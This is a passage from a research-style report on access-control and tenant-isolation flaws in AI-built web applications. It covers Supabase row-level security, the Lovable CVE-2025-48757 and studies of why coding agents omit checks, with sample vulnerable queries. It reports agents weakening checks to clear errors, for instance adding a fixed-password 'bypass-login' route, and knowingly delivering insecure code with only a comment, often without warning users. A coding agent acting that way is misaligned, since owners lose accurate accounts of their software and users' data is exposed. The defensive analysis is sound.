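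The agents did much worse on authorization. They handled basic requirements reasonably well but struggled as the rules became more complex, even though the prompts gave clear and detailed guidance. Improper authorization in the applications' APIs was one of the most common problems, though neither SecurityWeek's article nor the abstract gives a count.

21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* describes an agent's code for deleting a product, which compared the caller with the product's owner only if the caller was logged in. A visitor who hadn't logged in could therefore delete any product. The agent had evidently recognized that ownership mattered, and a reviewer looking for an owner check would have found one.

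DryRun Security, which sells an AI code reviewer, published its *Agentic Coding Security Report* in March 2026 (TechIntelPro, *DryRun Security Research*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, the company had Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each build two applications feature by feature through pull requests. One application tracked children's allergies and family contacts, and the other was an online racing game. The specifications contained no security guidance.

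DryRun's own reviewer scanned each of the 30 pull requests and reported at least one flaw in 26 of them. Broken access control was the most widespread problem, and all three agents introduced it in both applications. Claude's version of the game had an insecure direct object reference, the invoice bug, from the second pull request to the end of the project.

Most of DryRun's access-control findings were cruder, however, mainly sensitive or destructive operations that anyone could call without logging in. In this report's terms, those are missing authentication checks. Help Net Security mentions no exploit tests or human confirmation of the findings either.

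DryRun's total of 143 issues may count the same flaw more than once, because it comes from 38 scans, apparently the 30 pull requests plus eight scans of whole codebases before and after the work. The six finished codebases had a total of 53 issues. The starting code for the allergy application already had nine, and Codex's finished version had eight.

### A contrary result from Xint

Xint, which sells automated security testing, expected to find many missing ownership checks in AI-built applications but found far fewer. For *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, it scanned 28 codebases. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had built 27 of them from scratch. Some were URL shorteners built to a careful specification, and others were simple message boards built from a casual request with no security guidance. The last codebase was Gnuboard7,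 a large system for running message boards that AI had rewritten from an older one to make it more secure.

Xint had 434 findings after removing duplicates and false alarms. Authorization flaws accounted for 22 of the 196 findings in the small applications (11%) and 66 of the 238 in Gnuboard7 (28%), where they were the largest category. Two of the 23 critical flaws in the small applications concerned authorization.

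Xint found that the models consistently added the right check in straightforward cases, such as stopping one user from editing another's post. Their checks failed when permissions were more fine-grained. In Xint's example, a user who manages board X can also edit board Y, which someone else manages, because the code checks that the user is a manager but not that they manage that board. The accountant could open another firm's invoices for the same reason. The models' success with simple ownership checks in Xint's small applications is therefore weak evidence that they would keep tenants' data separate.

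Xint hypothesizes that a check on a user's own post is easy because everything it needs is in one place, while in a big application the rule covers hundreds of addresses and a few are always missed. The result deserves attention because it contradicted Xint's expectation and came from the newest models used in any of these builds. But it is weaker than it first appears, for several reasons.

The first is that 11% and 28% are shares of all findings, so they depend on what else the scanner reported. In the small applications, 71 findings concerned resource exhaustion, such as missing limits on how often a user may send requests, compared with 22 in Gnuboard7. Without that category, authorization makes up 18% of the findings in the small applications and 31% in Gnuboard7, which is a narrower gap.

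Xint's count of 22 authorization flaws in 27 small applications is also not especially low. Xint doesn't report how many of the applications had at least one, so the flaws could be spread across most of them or concentrated in a minority.

Gnuboard7 is also only one application. It differs from the other 27 in size and in being an AI rewrite of an existing system, so some of the 66 flaws may have come from the older design. Xint is also inconsistent about how it confirmed its findings. When describing its method, it presents all 434 as proven exploitable, but in its caveats it says they were checked against the source code and not run as live exploits.

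### What explains the disagreement

The table sets the five builds side by side.

| Build | Models or agents | Applications | How flaws were found | Result for access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, by Vero and colleagues | 11 models, none later than early 2025 | 392 tasks | functional tests and exploits | part of 10 of the 28 scenarios, pooled with other flaws |
| Turku thesis, by Khan | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 backends | scanners, then a manual audit of 30 | scanners found no bypass, the manual audit found several |
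| Tenzai, as told by SecurityWeek | Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin | 15 | static analysers, AI agents, human verification | basic rules mostly right, complex ones often wrong |
| DryRun, as told by Help Net Security | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | the company's AI reviewer | present with every agent in both applications |
| Xint | Claude and GPT models up to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 27 small, 1 large | the company's AI scanner | 11% of findings in the small ones, 28% in the large one |

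The sharpest conflict is between DryRun, which found access-control flaws everywhere, and Xint, which found that simple checks were usually in place. Xint credits the AI companies with real improvement, and the newest models it tested came out after DryRun's test. But both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in DryRun's it left an object-reference flaw in the finished game. Tenzai had already found that agents from late 2025 got basic rules right and complex ones wrong, the same pattern Xint describes. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but Xint's data can't show this because Xint doesn't break down its authorization findings by model.

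More detailed specifications don't account for the difference either. Tenzai's prompts spelled out the authorization rules and the agents still broke the complicated ones, while Xint's models added ownership checks to a message board after a casual request that mentioned none. In a related test, Vero and colleagues gave three models either the OpenAPI specification or a plain description of the same backend. The specification raised o3-mini's share of working backends by 8.1 percentage points, but its share of backends that were both working and secure by only 2.8. For all three models, the proportion of working backends that were secure stayed about the same or fell slightly. A list of addresses and data formats makes it easier to write code that works, but it doesn't specify who may see which record.

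Whether the model can infer the rule from similar applications probably matters more. Nearly every message board lets authors edit only their own posts, and a model's training data includes many message boards. A rule about which managers control which boards is specific to one application, and the code has to apply it correctly everywhere it matters. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

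The detection method can completely change the answer, as Khan's backends show. Vero and colleagues found something similar when they ran Snyk Code, a commercial static analyser, on 237 working backends written by o1. It missed 64 that their exploits had broken and flagged 25 that the exploits had not broken, 16 of which were false alarms. Detection method doesn't explain Xint's result, though, because the same scanner found few authorization flaws in the small applications and 66 in the large one. It may still have missed some in the small ones, since Xint scanned each application only once.

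Part of the conflict comes from how the two companies count. Suppose ten small applications have ten flaws each, and exactly one flaw in each application is an authorization flaw. DryRun would report that access control fails in every application, while Xint would report that it makes up 10% of the findings, behind more common problems. Both would be accurate, but someone deciding whether to ship one of those applications would care more about DryRun's count.

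Assistants usually get simple ownership rules right and make more mistakes as permissions become more complicated. This is the most consistent observation, and Tenzai and Xint reached it separately, with different tools and mostly different models. It also fits the field audit, in which larger applications had more flaws. But larger applications tend to have both more code and more complicated permissions, and no study has varied the permission rules while keeping the rest of the application the same.

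## Missing tenant filters and insecure defaults

Tenant isolation means that each customer can see only its own rows. This rule is simpler than one about which managers may edit which boards, but almost every query in the application has to apply it.

In the usual design, all tenants share the same tables, and each table has a column, often called `tenant_id`, that records which customer owns each row. The database handles this column like any other and returns every row that matches a query, so every query needs a tenant filter, which is an owner filter where the owner is an organization.

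### A project tracker with two tenants

Suppose two companies, Ash (tenant 1) and Birch (tenant 2), use the same project tracker. Its `tasks` table holds four rows.

| id | tenant_id | title | notes | assignee_id |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Renew the lease | Landlord wants more rent | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | Redesign the logo | Budget approved | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | Close the Lyon office | Do not renew the contract | 20 |
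| 4 | 2 | Order laptops | Budget is tight | 21 |

A second table, `people`, holds names and phone numbers. Ash owns row 10, and Birch owns rows 20 and 21. Row 20 is Hana's record, which Birch created. Hana is a freelancer who works for both companies, and when Ash gave her a task, the tracker reused that record.

The page that lists a company's tasks uses a correct query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tasks
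WHERE tenant_id = :tenant;
```

The application fills in `:tenant` from the user's login session. For someone at Ash, the query returns tasks 1 and 2.

The search page looks for a word in the title or the notes:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tasks
WHERE tenant_id = :tenant
  AND title ILIKE :text
   OR notes ILIKE :text;
```

The filter is there, but AND binds more tightly than OR in SQL, so the filter restricts only the title search. When someone at Ash searches for "renew", the query returns task 1 and Birch's task 3, because its notes contain the word. An empty search returns all four tasks. Putting parentheses around the two text conditions fixes the bug.

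A report shows each task with the phone number of the person assigned to it:

```sql
SELECT t.title, p.name, p.phone
FROM tasks t
LEFT JOIN people p ON p.id = t.assignee_id
WHERE t.tenant_id = :tenant;
```

This filter covers `tasks` but not `people`. Ash's report contains no Birch tasks, but beside task 2 it prints the phone number from Birch's record of Hana. If the tracker accepts any `assignee_id` a user submits, someone at Ash could assign a task to person 21 and get that number too.

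Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, measured how much such joins could expose in a live hotel-management system run by their own organization. About two fifths of the table relationships they audited crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst one, 15.72% of rows crossed, because hotels shared a guest registry. Every crossing record the researchers inspected held a name and a telephone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a developer can't judge the danger of an unfiltered join by reading the query. These rates come from one database and won't carry over to others.

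The tracker's export feature lets users tick tasks and download them:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tasks
WHERE id = ANY(:ticked);
```

The browser sends the numbers of the ticked tasks, and the handler uses them without checking whose tasks they are. A user at Ash who adds task numbers 3 and 4 to the request downloads both of Birch's tasks.

Finally, a background job emails a weekly summary to each company's administrator:

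```sql
SELECT title, notes FROM tasks;
```

No user is logged in when the job runs, so it can't get the tenant from a session. It should run a separate filtered query for each tenant. If it instead runs the unfiltered query once and emails the result to everyone, both companies receive all four tasks, without anyone attacking the system.

None of these queries raises an error, and they all return the right rows while the tracker has only one customer, so a developer who tests with one company's data will see nothing wrong.

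AI features that search documents by relevance also need a tenant filter. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports that document retrieval without an authorization condition leaked another tenant's data in 98–100% of test probes.

### What one forgotten line costs

A team can write the tenant condition in every handler, as the tracker does, or enforce it in one shared place. The table compares four designs.

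| Where the application enforces isolation | If a developer forgets the condition in a query | The mistake that exposes data |
|---|---|---|
| In each handler | The query silently returns other tenants' rows | That same omission |
| In a shared query layer | No leak, because the layer adds the condition | Code that bypasses the layer can read every tenant's rows |
| In the database, through row-level security | No leak, because the database adds the condition | A new table without row-level security is open to every tenant |
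| In separate databases | No leak, because other tenants' rows are elsewhere | Connecting to the wrong database exposes everything in it |

The handler design leaves the most chances for failure. Baig and colleagues point out that with n operations over m tables, a developer can forget the filter in on the order of n × m places. Giving each customer a separate database leaves the fewest chances for failure, but the team must then apply every schema change to each database.

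Baig and colleagues built a shared query layer for AI agents that look up hotel data, and an ordinary web application could use the same design. The object that runs queries accepts only a special `Query` object and rejects plain SQL text with an error. Only one builder can make a `Query`. The builder requires a list of the tenants the caller may access and always adds the tenant filter. Developers declare joins instead of writing them in SQL, so the builder can filter the joined tables too.

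The builder also prevents an OR from widening the result, which happened in the tracker's search. The researchers tried four hostile conditions, including `1=1 OR` followed by another tenant's number, and each query returned only the permitted tenant's rows. When the list of permitted tenants is empty, the builder adds a condition that is always false, so the query returns no rows.

This layer's database account can still read every row, so any code that opens its own connection bypasses the filter. The researchers' static analysis found no tool that did so. In a stricter version, the account can read only filtered views of the tables, and the database refuses any query that names a table directly. The researchers had tried that version only on a local copy.

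The stricter version should also be faster for users with access to many tenants. For a user with 20 tenants, the shared layer's query took about 10.1 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the form of the query that views allow. Much of the difference probably comes from a missing index, which the researchers could not add to their read-only copy of the production database.

### Row-level security, step by step

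*Compliance in Databases* (2026) lists views, user-defined functions and query rewriting among the ways to enforce such rules inside a database. For AI-built applications, row-level security matters most because many of them use Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting service that relies on it.

Row-level security is off when a developer creates a PostgreSQL table, so any database role (an account or group of accounts) with access to the table can reach all its rows. Two commands protect the tracker's tasks:

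```sql
ALTER TABLE tasks ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_tenant ON tasks
  USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant')::int)
  WITH CHECK (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant')::int);
```

The first command alone hides every row, because PostgreSQL denies all access to a table that has row-level security enabled but no policy (*Row Security Policies*). The policy then allows access to the rows that belong to the caller's tenant. The application stores that tenant's number in `app.tenant` at the start of each request.

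The USING condition controls which existing rows a query can read, change or delete. The WITH CHECK condition applies to rows that a query adds or changes. If the developer leaves out WITH CHECK, PostgreSQL applies the USING condition to those rows too. If the developer writes `WITH CHECK (true)`, someone at Ash can create a task in Birch's account.

With the policy in place, the faulty search no longer returns task 3, and the export leaves out tasks 3 and 4. The report leaks Hana's phone number until `people` has its own policy, because each policy protects only one table.

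Some database roles bypass policies. PostgreSQL exempts superusers, roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute and normally the table's owner, although a developer can apply the policies to the owner with the `FORCE` option. If an application connects as the owner, even correct policies may therefore have no effect. According to Supabase's *Row Level Security*, Supabase's `service_role` also bypasses policies. If the weekly summary runs under that role, it still sends all four tasks to both companies. Views also bypass policies by default because they usually run with their creator's rights.

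Reused database connections can also leak data between tenants. Applications often keep a connection open and pass it from one request to the next. If Ash's tenant number stays in `app.tenant` and a request from Birch fails to replace it, Birch's user sees Ash's tasks even though every query is correct. Baig and colleagues avoided a similar risk by opening a new connection for each request, which took 638 milliseconds on their network.

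A policy can also be present and useless:

```sql
CREATE POLICY read_all ON tasks
  FOR SELECT USING (true);
```

The condition `USING (true)` is true for every row. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR, so adding `read_all` makes all four tasks readable even if `own_tenant` remains. An automatic check would still find row-level security switched on and a correct policy in place. It couldn't flag every `USING (true)` either, because that condition is right for public data. Supabase uses it for a table of announcements that anyone may read.

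Other policies look strict but depend on data the user controls. Supabase warns against basing a policy on the `user_metadata` field, which users can edit. If a policy read the tenant number from that field, users could choose their own tenant.

### CVE-2025-48757: sites built with Lovable

Lovable's generated sites typically let the browser query a Supabase database directly, using a key that anyone can read in the page's code. Supabase designed the key to be public, so row-level security has to stop visitors from reading other people's rows.

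On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, examined Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Palmer could read the site's whole `users` table, including the email addresses of about 500 people, by changing a query that the page sent. Palmer (2025) says in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable first denied the problem.

Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to test 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. It opened each home page, recorded the requests sent to outside services, and changed each request to fetch all the data. The script found 303 exposed web addresses in 170 projects, or 10.3% of those tested. Some returned tables of users and transactions, and others returned access keys for paid services.

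The script checked only home pages and never logged in, so it would have missed tables used elsewhere on a site. It may also have counted some tables that were meant to be public, since Palmer doesn't describe checking for them. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in a much larger share of applications, 64%, but their audit covered many more kinds of flaw.

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that another engineer independently described the problem on X on 14 April, after spending 47 minutes extracting home addresses, personal debt amounts and API keys from several sites. On 24 April Lovable released a security scan, but Palmer says it checked only whether a policy existed. Such a check would have passed a table with the `read_all` policy.

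Palmer tested Linkable again on 24 May. Its policies now appeared to restrict logged-in users, but removing the login token from a request restored full access. Palmer also added a record with `payment_status` set to `paid`, which bypassed the site's payment system.

The CVE record became public on 29 May 2025, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) lists a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. In that objection, Lovable doesn't deny that the data was exposed. Palmer's employer stood to gain from the publicity, but the second engineer's report supports the main finding.

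Lovable had told its users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it suggested a human security review for sensitive data. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, told Albergotti that web applications should avoid giving users direct access to the database. He said developers could set up direct access correctly, but the odds of doing so were "extremely low".

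### Later incidents

In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found the same kind of flaw in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said AI had written all the code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's database had no row-level security. Anyone with its public key could read private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens for agents, and could change data.

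Moltbook's team first secured three tables and then four more, but strangers could still edit any post. After the team blocked that, the researchers found more exposed tables. The team made the last fix just over three hours after the researchers first contacted them.

A month later, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 flaws in an education application that Lovable had featured on its own site. One access check was backwards, so it blocked logged-in users (over-restriction) and admitted everyone else (under-restriction). The mistake exposed 18,697 user records, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Visitors could also delete accounts and change credit balances without logging in (TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*). Lovable said users were responsible for fixing security problems before publishing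 (SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*).

In April 2026, an anonymous user reported that they could read other customers' chat histories and source code on Lovable's own platform from a free account. Lovable denied a breach and said it had poorly explained what making a project "public" meant, then conceded that this reply had not properly addressed its mistake (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026, *Lovable denies mass data breach*). Lovable and its customers had evidently understood the intended policy differently.

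Larger counts are also hard to interpret when it is unclear which assets should be public. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (May 2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Many of the rest may have been ordinary public websites.

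### Safer defaults at Supabase

Supabase has since changed several defaults. It now switches on row-level security for tables created in its dashboard and emails project owners about tables that lack it, according to its review of its 2025 security work (Supabase, 2026). Coding agents often create tables with SQL commands instead. For those tables, the owner has to set up a trigger that switches on row-level security automatically.

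Supabase later changed its default grants, the permissions that determine whether a role can use a table at all. Previously, visitors who had not logged in could read and write every new table in the database's public section unless row-level security stopped them. Supabase announced in *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) that new tables would be unreachable through its web API until someone explicitly granted access. The change began rolling out as the default for new projects on 30 May 2026, and Supabase scheduled it for existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their old grants.

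Supabase says it changed the default because agents and scripts now create many tables that nobody reviews, whereas people used to review each change to a database. Under the new default, a developer who forgets the grant gets an error instead of a public table. The error message includes a command that would fix the error, such as one that grants read access to visitors who have not logged in. An agent that runs only that command, without enabling row-level security, would let every visitor read the table. Under any default, someone still has to write the `own_tenant` policy.

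### Open routes, browser checks and copied fields

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Iha et al., 2026) concludes from a survey of the research that generated code takes the insecure option unless developers state their security requirements. It also notes that audits have found security functions that were only placeholders.

In many web frameworks, a new route (an address and method that the application answers) is open to everyone until a developer adds an access check. Most of DryRun's access-control findings were routes left open this way. An application is safer if it requires a login on every route except those listed as public, because a developer who forgets to list a route then blocks legitimate visitors instead of exposing the route to everyone.

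Some applications check permissions only in the browser, where users can bypass the check. The tracker might hide its Delete button from ordinary members while the server still accepts their delete requests. Palmer describes this mismatch in sites built with Lovable.

The property-level failure that let visitors sign up as administrators can also break tenant isolation, if a handler copies request fields straight into a record:

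```python
task = Task(**request.json)
```

If someone at Ash adds `tenant_id` with the value 2, the task appears in Birch's tracker. A safe handler lists the fields that users may set and takes the tenant from the login session.

The `own_tenant` policy would reject that task, but a tenant policy wouldn't stop customers from marking their own orders as paid, because the orders belong to them. PostgreSQL can prevent this with column permissions, which let a role change some columns of a table but not others.

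### No direct measurement of tenant isolation

No published study appears to directly measure how often AI-written applications fail to keep tenants apart. The known incidents can't supply a rate, and most of them exposed data to people who had not logged in. Outsiders can find flaws of that kind by browsing a site, but confirming a leak between tenants usually requires accounts at two customer organizations.

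The closest measurement comes from a small experiment in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026). Models wrote database queries under policies that limited each role to certain rows, such as those of one department or region. The experiment covered 298 combinations of query and role from five databases.

| Model | Broke the access policy | Restricted too much |
|---|---|---|
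| GPT-5 | 2.15% | 9.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.82% | 9.93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.97% | 5.64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 50.34% | 0.94% |

The two strongest models rarely broke the policy and were more often too restrictive. All four models are now old, and the task was easier than building an application in one respect, because the researchers had already defined which rows each role could access.

Even a low error rate per query can add up across an application. If a model had an independent 2% chance of omitting the tenant filter from each query, an application with 40 queries would have a 55% chance of at least one leak. Real omissions probably aren't independent, since an assistant that builds one export without the filter may repeat the omission in the next.

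## Why the checks are left out and which instructions bring them back

An agent that omits a tenant filter may never have had the rule, may have lost track of it halfway through the project, or may have dropped it to get a page working. Better instructions would help with some of these causes more than others. Deng and colleagues tried to establish the cause of each of the 1,186 flaws they confirmed in live applications. Two of the researchers separately read the faulty code, the commits that produced it and the surrounding comments, then described in their own words how each flaw got in. The two sets of descriptions agreed well (a kappa of 0.82), and the researchers merged them into eight failure modes in three classes.

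| Class | Failure mode | What happens | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code breaks a rule that the request never mentioned | 658 | 55.5% |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a security step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 | 6.1% |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code relies on a function or safeguard that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
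| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The user asks for something unsafe and the agent complies | 9 | 0.8% |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The agent builds something that only needs to look finished | 174 | 14.7% |
| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent weakens a check to clear an error | 100 | 8.4% |
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | The agent protects one part of the code but not others that need it | 110 | 9.3% |
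| Memory | Forgotten obligations | The agent postpones a security task and never returns to it | 50 | 4.2% |

These counts cover flaws of every kind. Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the 339 access-control flaws fall under each of the eight modes, but they name access control as a leading category in five of them: hidden rules, demo design, function fixes, incomplete propagation and forgotten obligations.

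### Rules that nobody stated

Deng and colleagues' examples of hidden rules include hashing passwords, validating input and enforcing security checks on the server. The application looks the same to its owner with or without them, so their absence can go unnoticed.

For authorization, this category combines two different problems. One is following rules that apply to every web application, such as checking permissions on the server, which a good programmer does without being asked. The other is following rules specific to one business, such as letting accountants at the same firm share a ledger.

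Users have little reason to mention access rules, because they usually describe a feature from the point of view of someone who is allowed to use it. For example, a user might ask for a page that exports tasks without saying who shouldn't get them. Few applications have a documented access policy, and *Reparo* (2026), which presents a tool for generating access policies from a project's contents, notes that the policies developers do write are often incomplete, outdated or wrong.

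The figure of 658 is uncertain because repositories rarely include the conversation between the user and the agent. Deng and colleagues could identify an insecure instruction only if the repository contained some trace of it, and they say this is why they found only nine. Some of the 658 flaws may therefore have occurred because a user asked for open access or an agent didn't follow a rule it had been given.

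### Partial guards, shortcuts and fixes

In one audited application, the agent wrote a function that rejects any request without an API key and attached it to a new group of routes. Such a function is called middleware because it runs between the arrival of a request and the handler that answers it. A simplified version looks like this:

```js
function validateApiKey(req, res, next) {
  if (!hasValidKey(req)) return res.status(401).end();
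  next();
}

app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router);

app.post('/extract-frames-scene', extractFrames);
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', transcribe);
```

The `app.use` line applies the guard to every address that begins with `/api/v1`. The addresses of the two older routes below it don't begin that way, so requests to them never reach the guard. Eleven older handlers stayed unguarded this way. The new code is correct, but the flaw is in lines the agent didn't change.

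Checking a key is closer to authentication than to authorization, but owner checks can be applied just as unevenly. If the project tracker had started with one customer and later gained a second, an agent might add the tenant filter to each new query but not to the old ones. Agents also do the reverse, adding a route that bypasses a check the rest of the application enforces. Deng and colleagues rated about two thirds of these 110 flaws critical or high.

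Demo-oriented design includes placeholder permission checks that are good enough for a demonstration. Function fixes often remove or bypass an existing check because it gets in the way. In one application, logging in through Supabase produced an error, and the agent worked around it by adding a `bypass-login` route with a fixed username and password. Row-level security can lead to the same kind of fix. If it is enabled on a table with no policy, a page that should list tasks comes up empty, and adding the `read_all` policy shown earlier would fill it.

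Forgotten obligations are the rarest of the five modes but the most severe, with 90% rated critical or high. One login route contained a comment reminding the developer to add password verification once the database had a password column. Nobody added it, so the live site logged in anyone who entered a registered email address.

### Replaying 70 past flaws

Deng and colleagues then tested which changes to the agent or its instructions would have prevented the flaws. They selected 70 flaws from seven of the failure modes, leaving out hallucination because it is hard to reproduce. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent to build the same feature, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

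The baseline was an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra, OpenAI's mid-level model in that series, given a short request like one a non-expert would write. Each of the other seven configurations changed one thing. With three repeats, this gave 1,680 runs (70 × 8 × 3). The table shows how often the flaw returned, overall and for the four modes that matter most here, with the number of flaws replayed in brackets.

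| Configuration | All (70) | Hidden rules (22) | Incomplete propagation (10) | Demo design (14) | Function fixes (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% | 24.2% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 48.1% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 25.9% |
| Agent has a security-hardening skill | 11.9% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 25.9% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 22.9% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
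| Request adds "review your changes" | 23.8% | 24.2% | 10.0% | 26.2% | 40.7% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 23.8% | 37.0% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% | 40.9% | 20.0% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% | 36.4% | 30.0% | 54.8% | 55.6% |

A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. The security skill and the words "ready for production" each cut the rate by more than half, and their results differed by only two runs out of 210.

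With the phrase "ready for production" in the prompt, which states no security rule, flaws from hidden rules returned in only 4 of 66 runs, down from 16. In most of those cases the model must already have known the rule and needed a reason to apply it, so "knowledge defect" is a slightly misleading name for these flaws. But an agent can't learn from the phrase that accountants share a ledger. Flaws that depend on such a rule were also less likely to be in the sample, because Deng and colleagues replayed only flaws whose outcome they could judge explicitly.

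The detailed request nearly doubled the failure rate. Deng and colleagues concluded from the run records that the agent followed the technical instructions more literally and used less of its own judgment about security. Perhaps it treated a long list of instructions as a complete one. The formal API specifications in BaxBench didn't make working backends more secure either. Neither result is evidence against detailed security requirements, because none of the replay requests mentioned the rule under test.

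Moving from the weakest model to the middle one helped about as much as the security skill did, but moving to the strongest brought no further gain. Sol reproduced the flaw in 55 runs and Terra in 54. On hidden rules, they tied at 16 of 66. Sol did better on objective defects and worse on the other two classes, but the differences are six runs or fewer and could be chance. If a model lacks a reason to apply a rule, or a fact about the business, being more capable doesn't necessarily supply it. The comparison covers only one family of models, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether stronger models will eventually add the missing checks.

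Deng and colleagues don't report access-control flaws separately, so it is unknown how well these percentages apply to authorization. They also scored only whether the flaw came back, which means a run in which the agent locked out legitimate users would have counted as a success.

No configuration prevented every flaw, and results varied between identical runs. In 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and configuration, the three repeats didn't all give the same result. A team that tries a new instruction once and gets a safe application has therefore learned little about the instruction.

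### Naming a risk and shipping it anyway

Deng and colleagues read the records of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw and found that in 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the security risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. Often the agent left a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. The login route without password verification is an example from a finished application. Its comment correctly described the problem, but an owner who doesn't read code would never see it.

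Deng and colleagues recommend that coding tools stop an agent from finishing while a risk it has identified is unresolved. Their figure leaves out the runs in which an agent noticed a risk and fixed it, so it doesn't show that agents ignore a fifth of the risks they notice. In the other 344 failed runs, the agent may have noticed the risk without mentioning it.

Vechev found a wider gap by questioning agents directly, though only about memory errors in C and C++ projects. Three agents asked to review faulty code they had just written identified the bug in 69.9% of cases on average. Unless asked, agents rarely warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. When agents were asked why they had written the code that way, 76.5% of their explanations cited similar code elsewhere in the project that had the same weakness.

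"Review your changes" barely helped in the replay, which is odd if agents can find most of their own bugs. One difference is that Vechev asked separately, after the work was done, and only about code already known to be faulty, while the replay included the review as a clause in the original request. The type of flaw may matter more. A memory error is a bug in any program, but an invoice query with no owner filter looks correct unless the agent also considers who is supposed to see invoices.

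### Adding general security requirements

In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 build two versions of each of six small applications, including a blog, a task manager and an administrator dashboard. The two requests for each application were identical except that one ended with a list of general security requirements, including a requirement to authorize access to each resource for each user and to deny access by default.

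Scanners and manual tests, including attempts to reach other users' records, found 51 confirmed flaws in the plain versions and 24 in the versions with requirements. All 13 critical or high-severity flaws were in the plain versions. Missing access control accounted for part of the difference, and one plain version let anyone view its administrator log.

Andročec doesn't give the number of authorization flaws in each version. The twelve programs had 11 findings in total in OWASP's broken access control category, which also includes problems such as forged requests from other sites. The agent built each version only once, and one person judged every finding. The versions with requirements had fewer flaws in all six pairs, which is encouraging, but the variation between runs seen in the replay could explain part of the difference.

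In a much larger follow-up, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), Claude Code and Codex each built 100 applications with a paragraph of security requirements in the prompt and 100 without it. One requirement was that users should be able to act only on their own resources. The requirements reduced scanner findings by 35% overall, with a similar effect for both agents.

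That figure provides almost no evidence about owner filters, because the follow-up included no manual test of whether one user could reach another's records. Most of the reduction was in problems a scanner can detect from outside, such as missing security headers, unsafe cookie settings and error messages that disclose too much. The effect also seemed weaker in the more complex applications, although Andročec doesn't consider that established.

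The requirements also had side effects. Agents given them installed about twice as many software packages, some with known vulnerabilities, so high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398 even though those in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Agents also added login or session packages more often when the specification mentioned no users or sessions. Among 38 such pairs of applications, 36 of the versions with requirements included one of these packages, compared with 17 of the versions without them. If the added code requires a login on a page meant for everyone, it causes over-restriction.

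*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) reports a test by the security company IOActive in which nine models wrote code under six levels of security guidance. The lowest level didn't mention security, and the highest asked the model to review and fix its own output. The scores didn't rise steadily with the amount of guidance.

| Model | No mention of security | "Write secure code" | Examples of secure and insecure code | Self-review |
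|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 59.1% | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 54.1% | 51.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 60.3% | 53.9% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

Five of the nine models scored lower with the instruction "write secure code" than at any other level. Most of those five are old or small, and both Claude models improved with the same phrase. In a separate test, a security skill raised the score of OpenAI's Codex application with GPT-5.4 from 78.7% to 83.8%.

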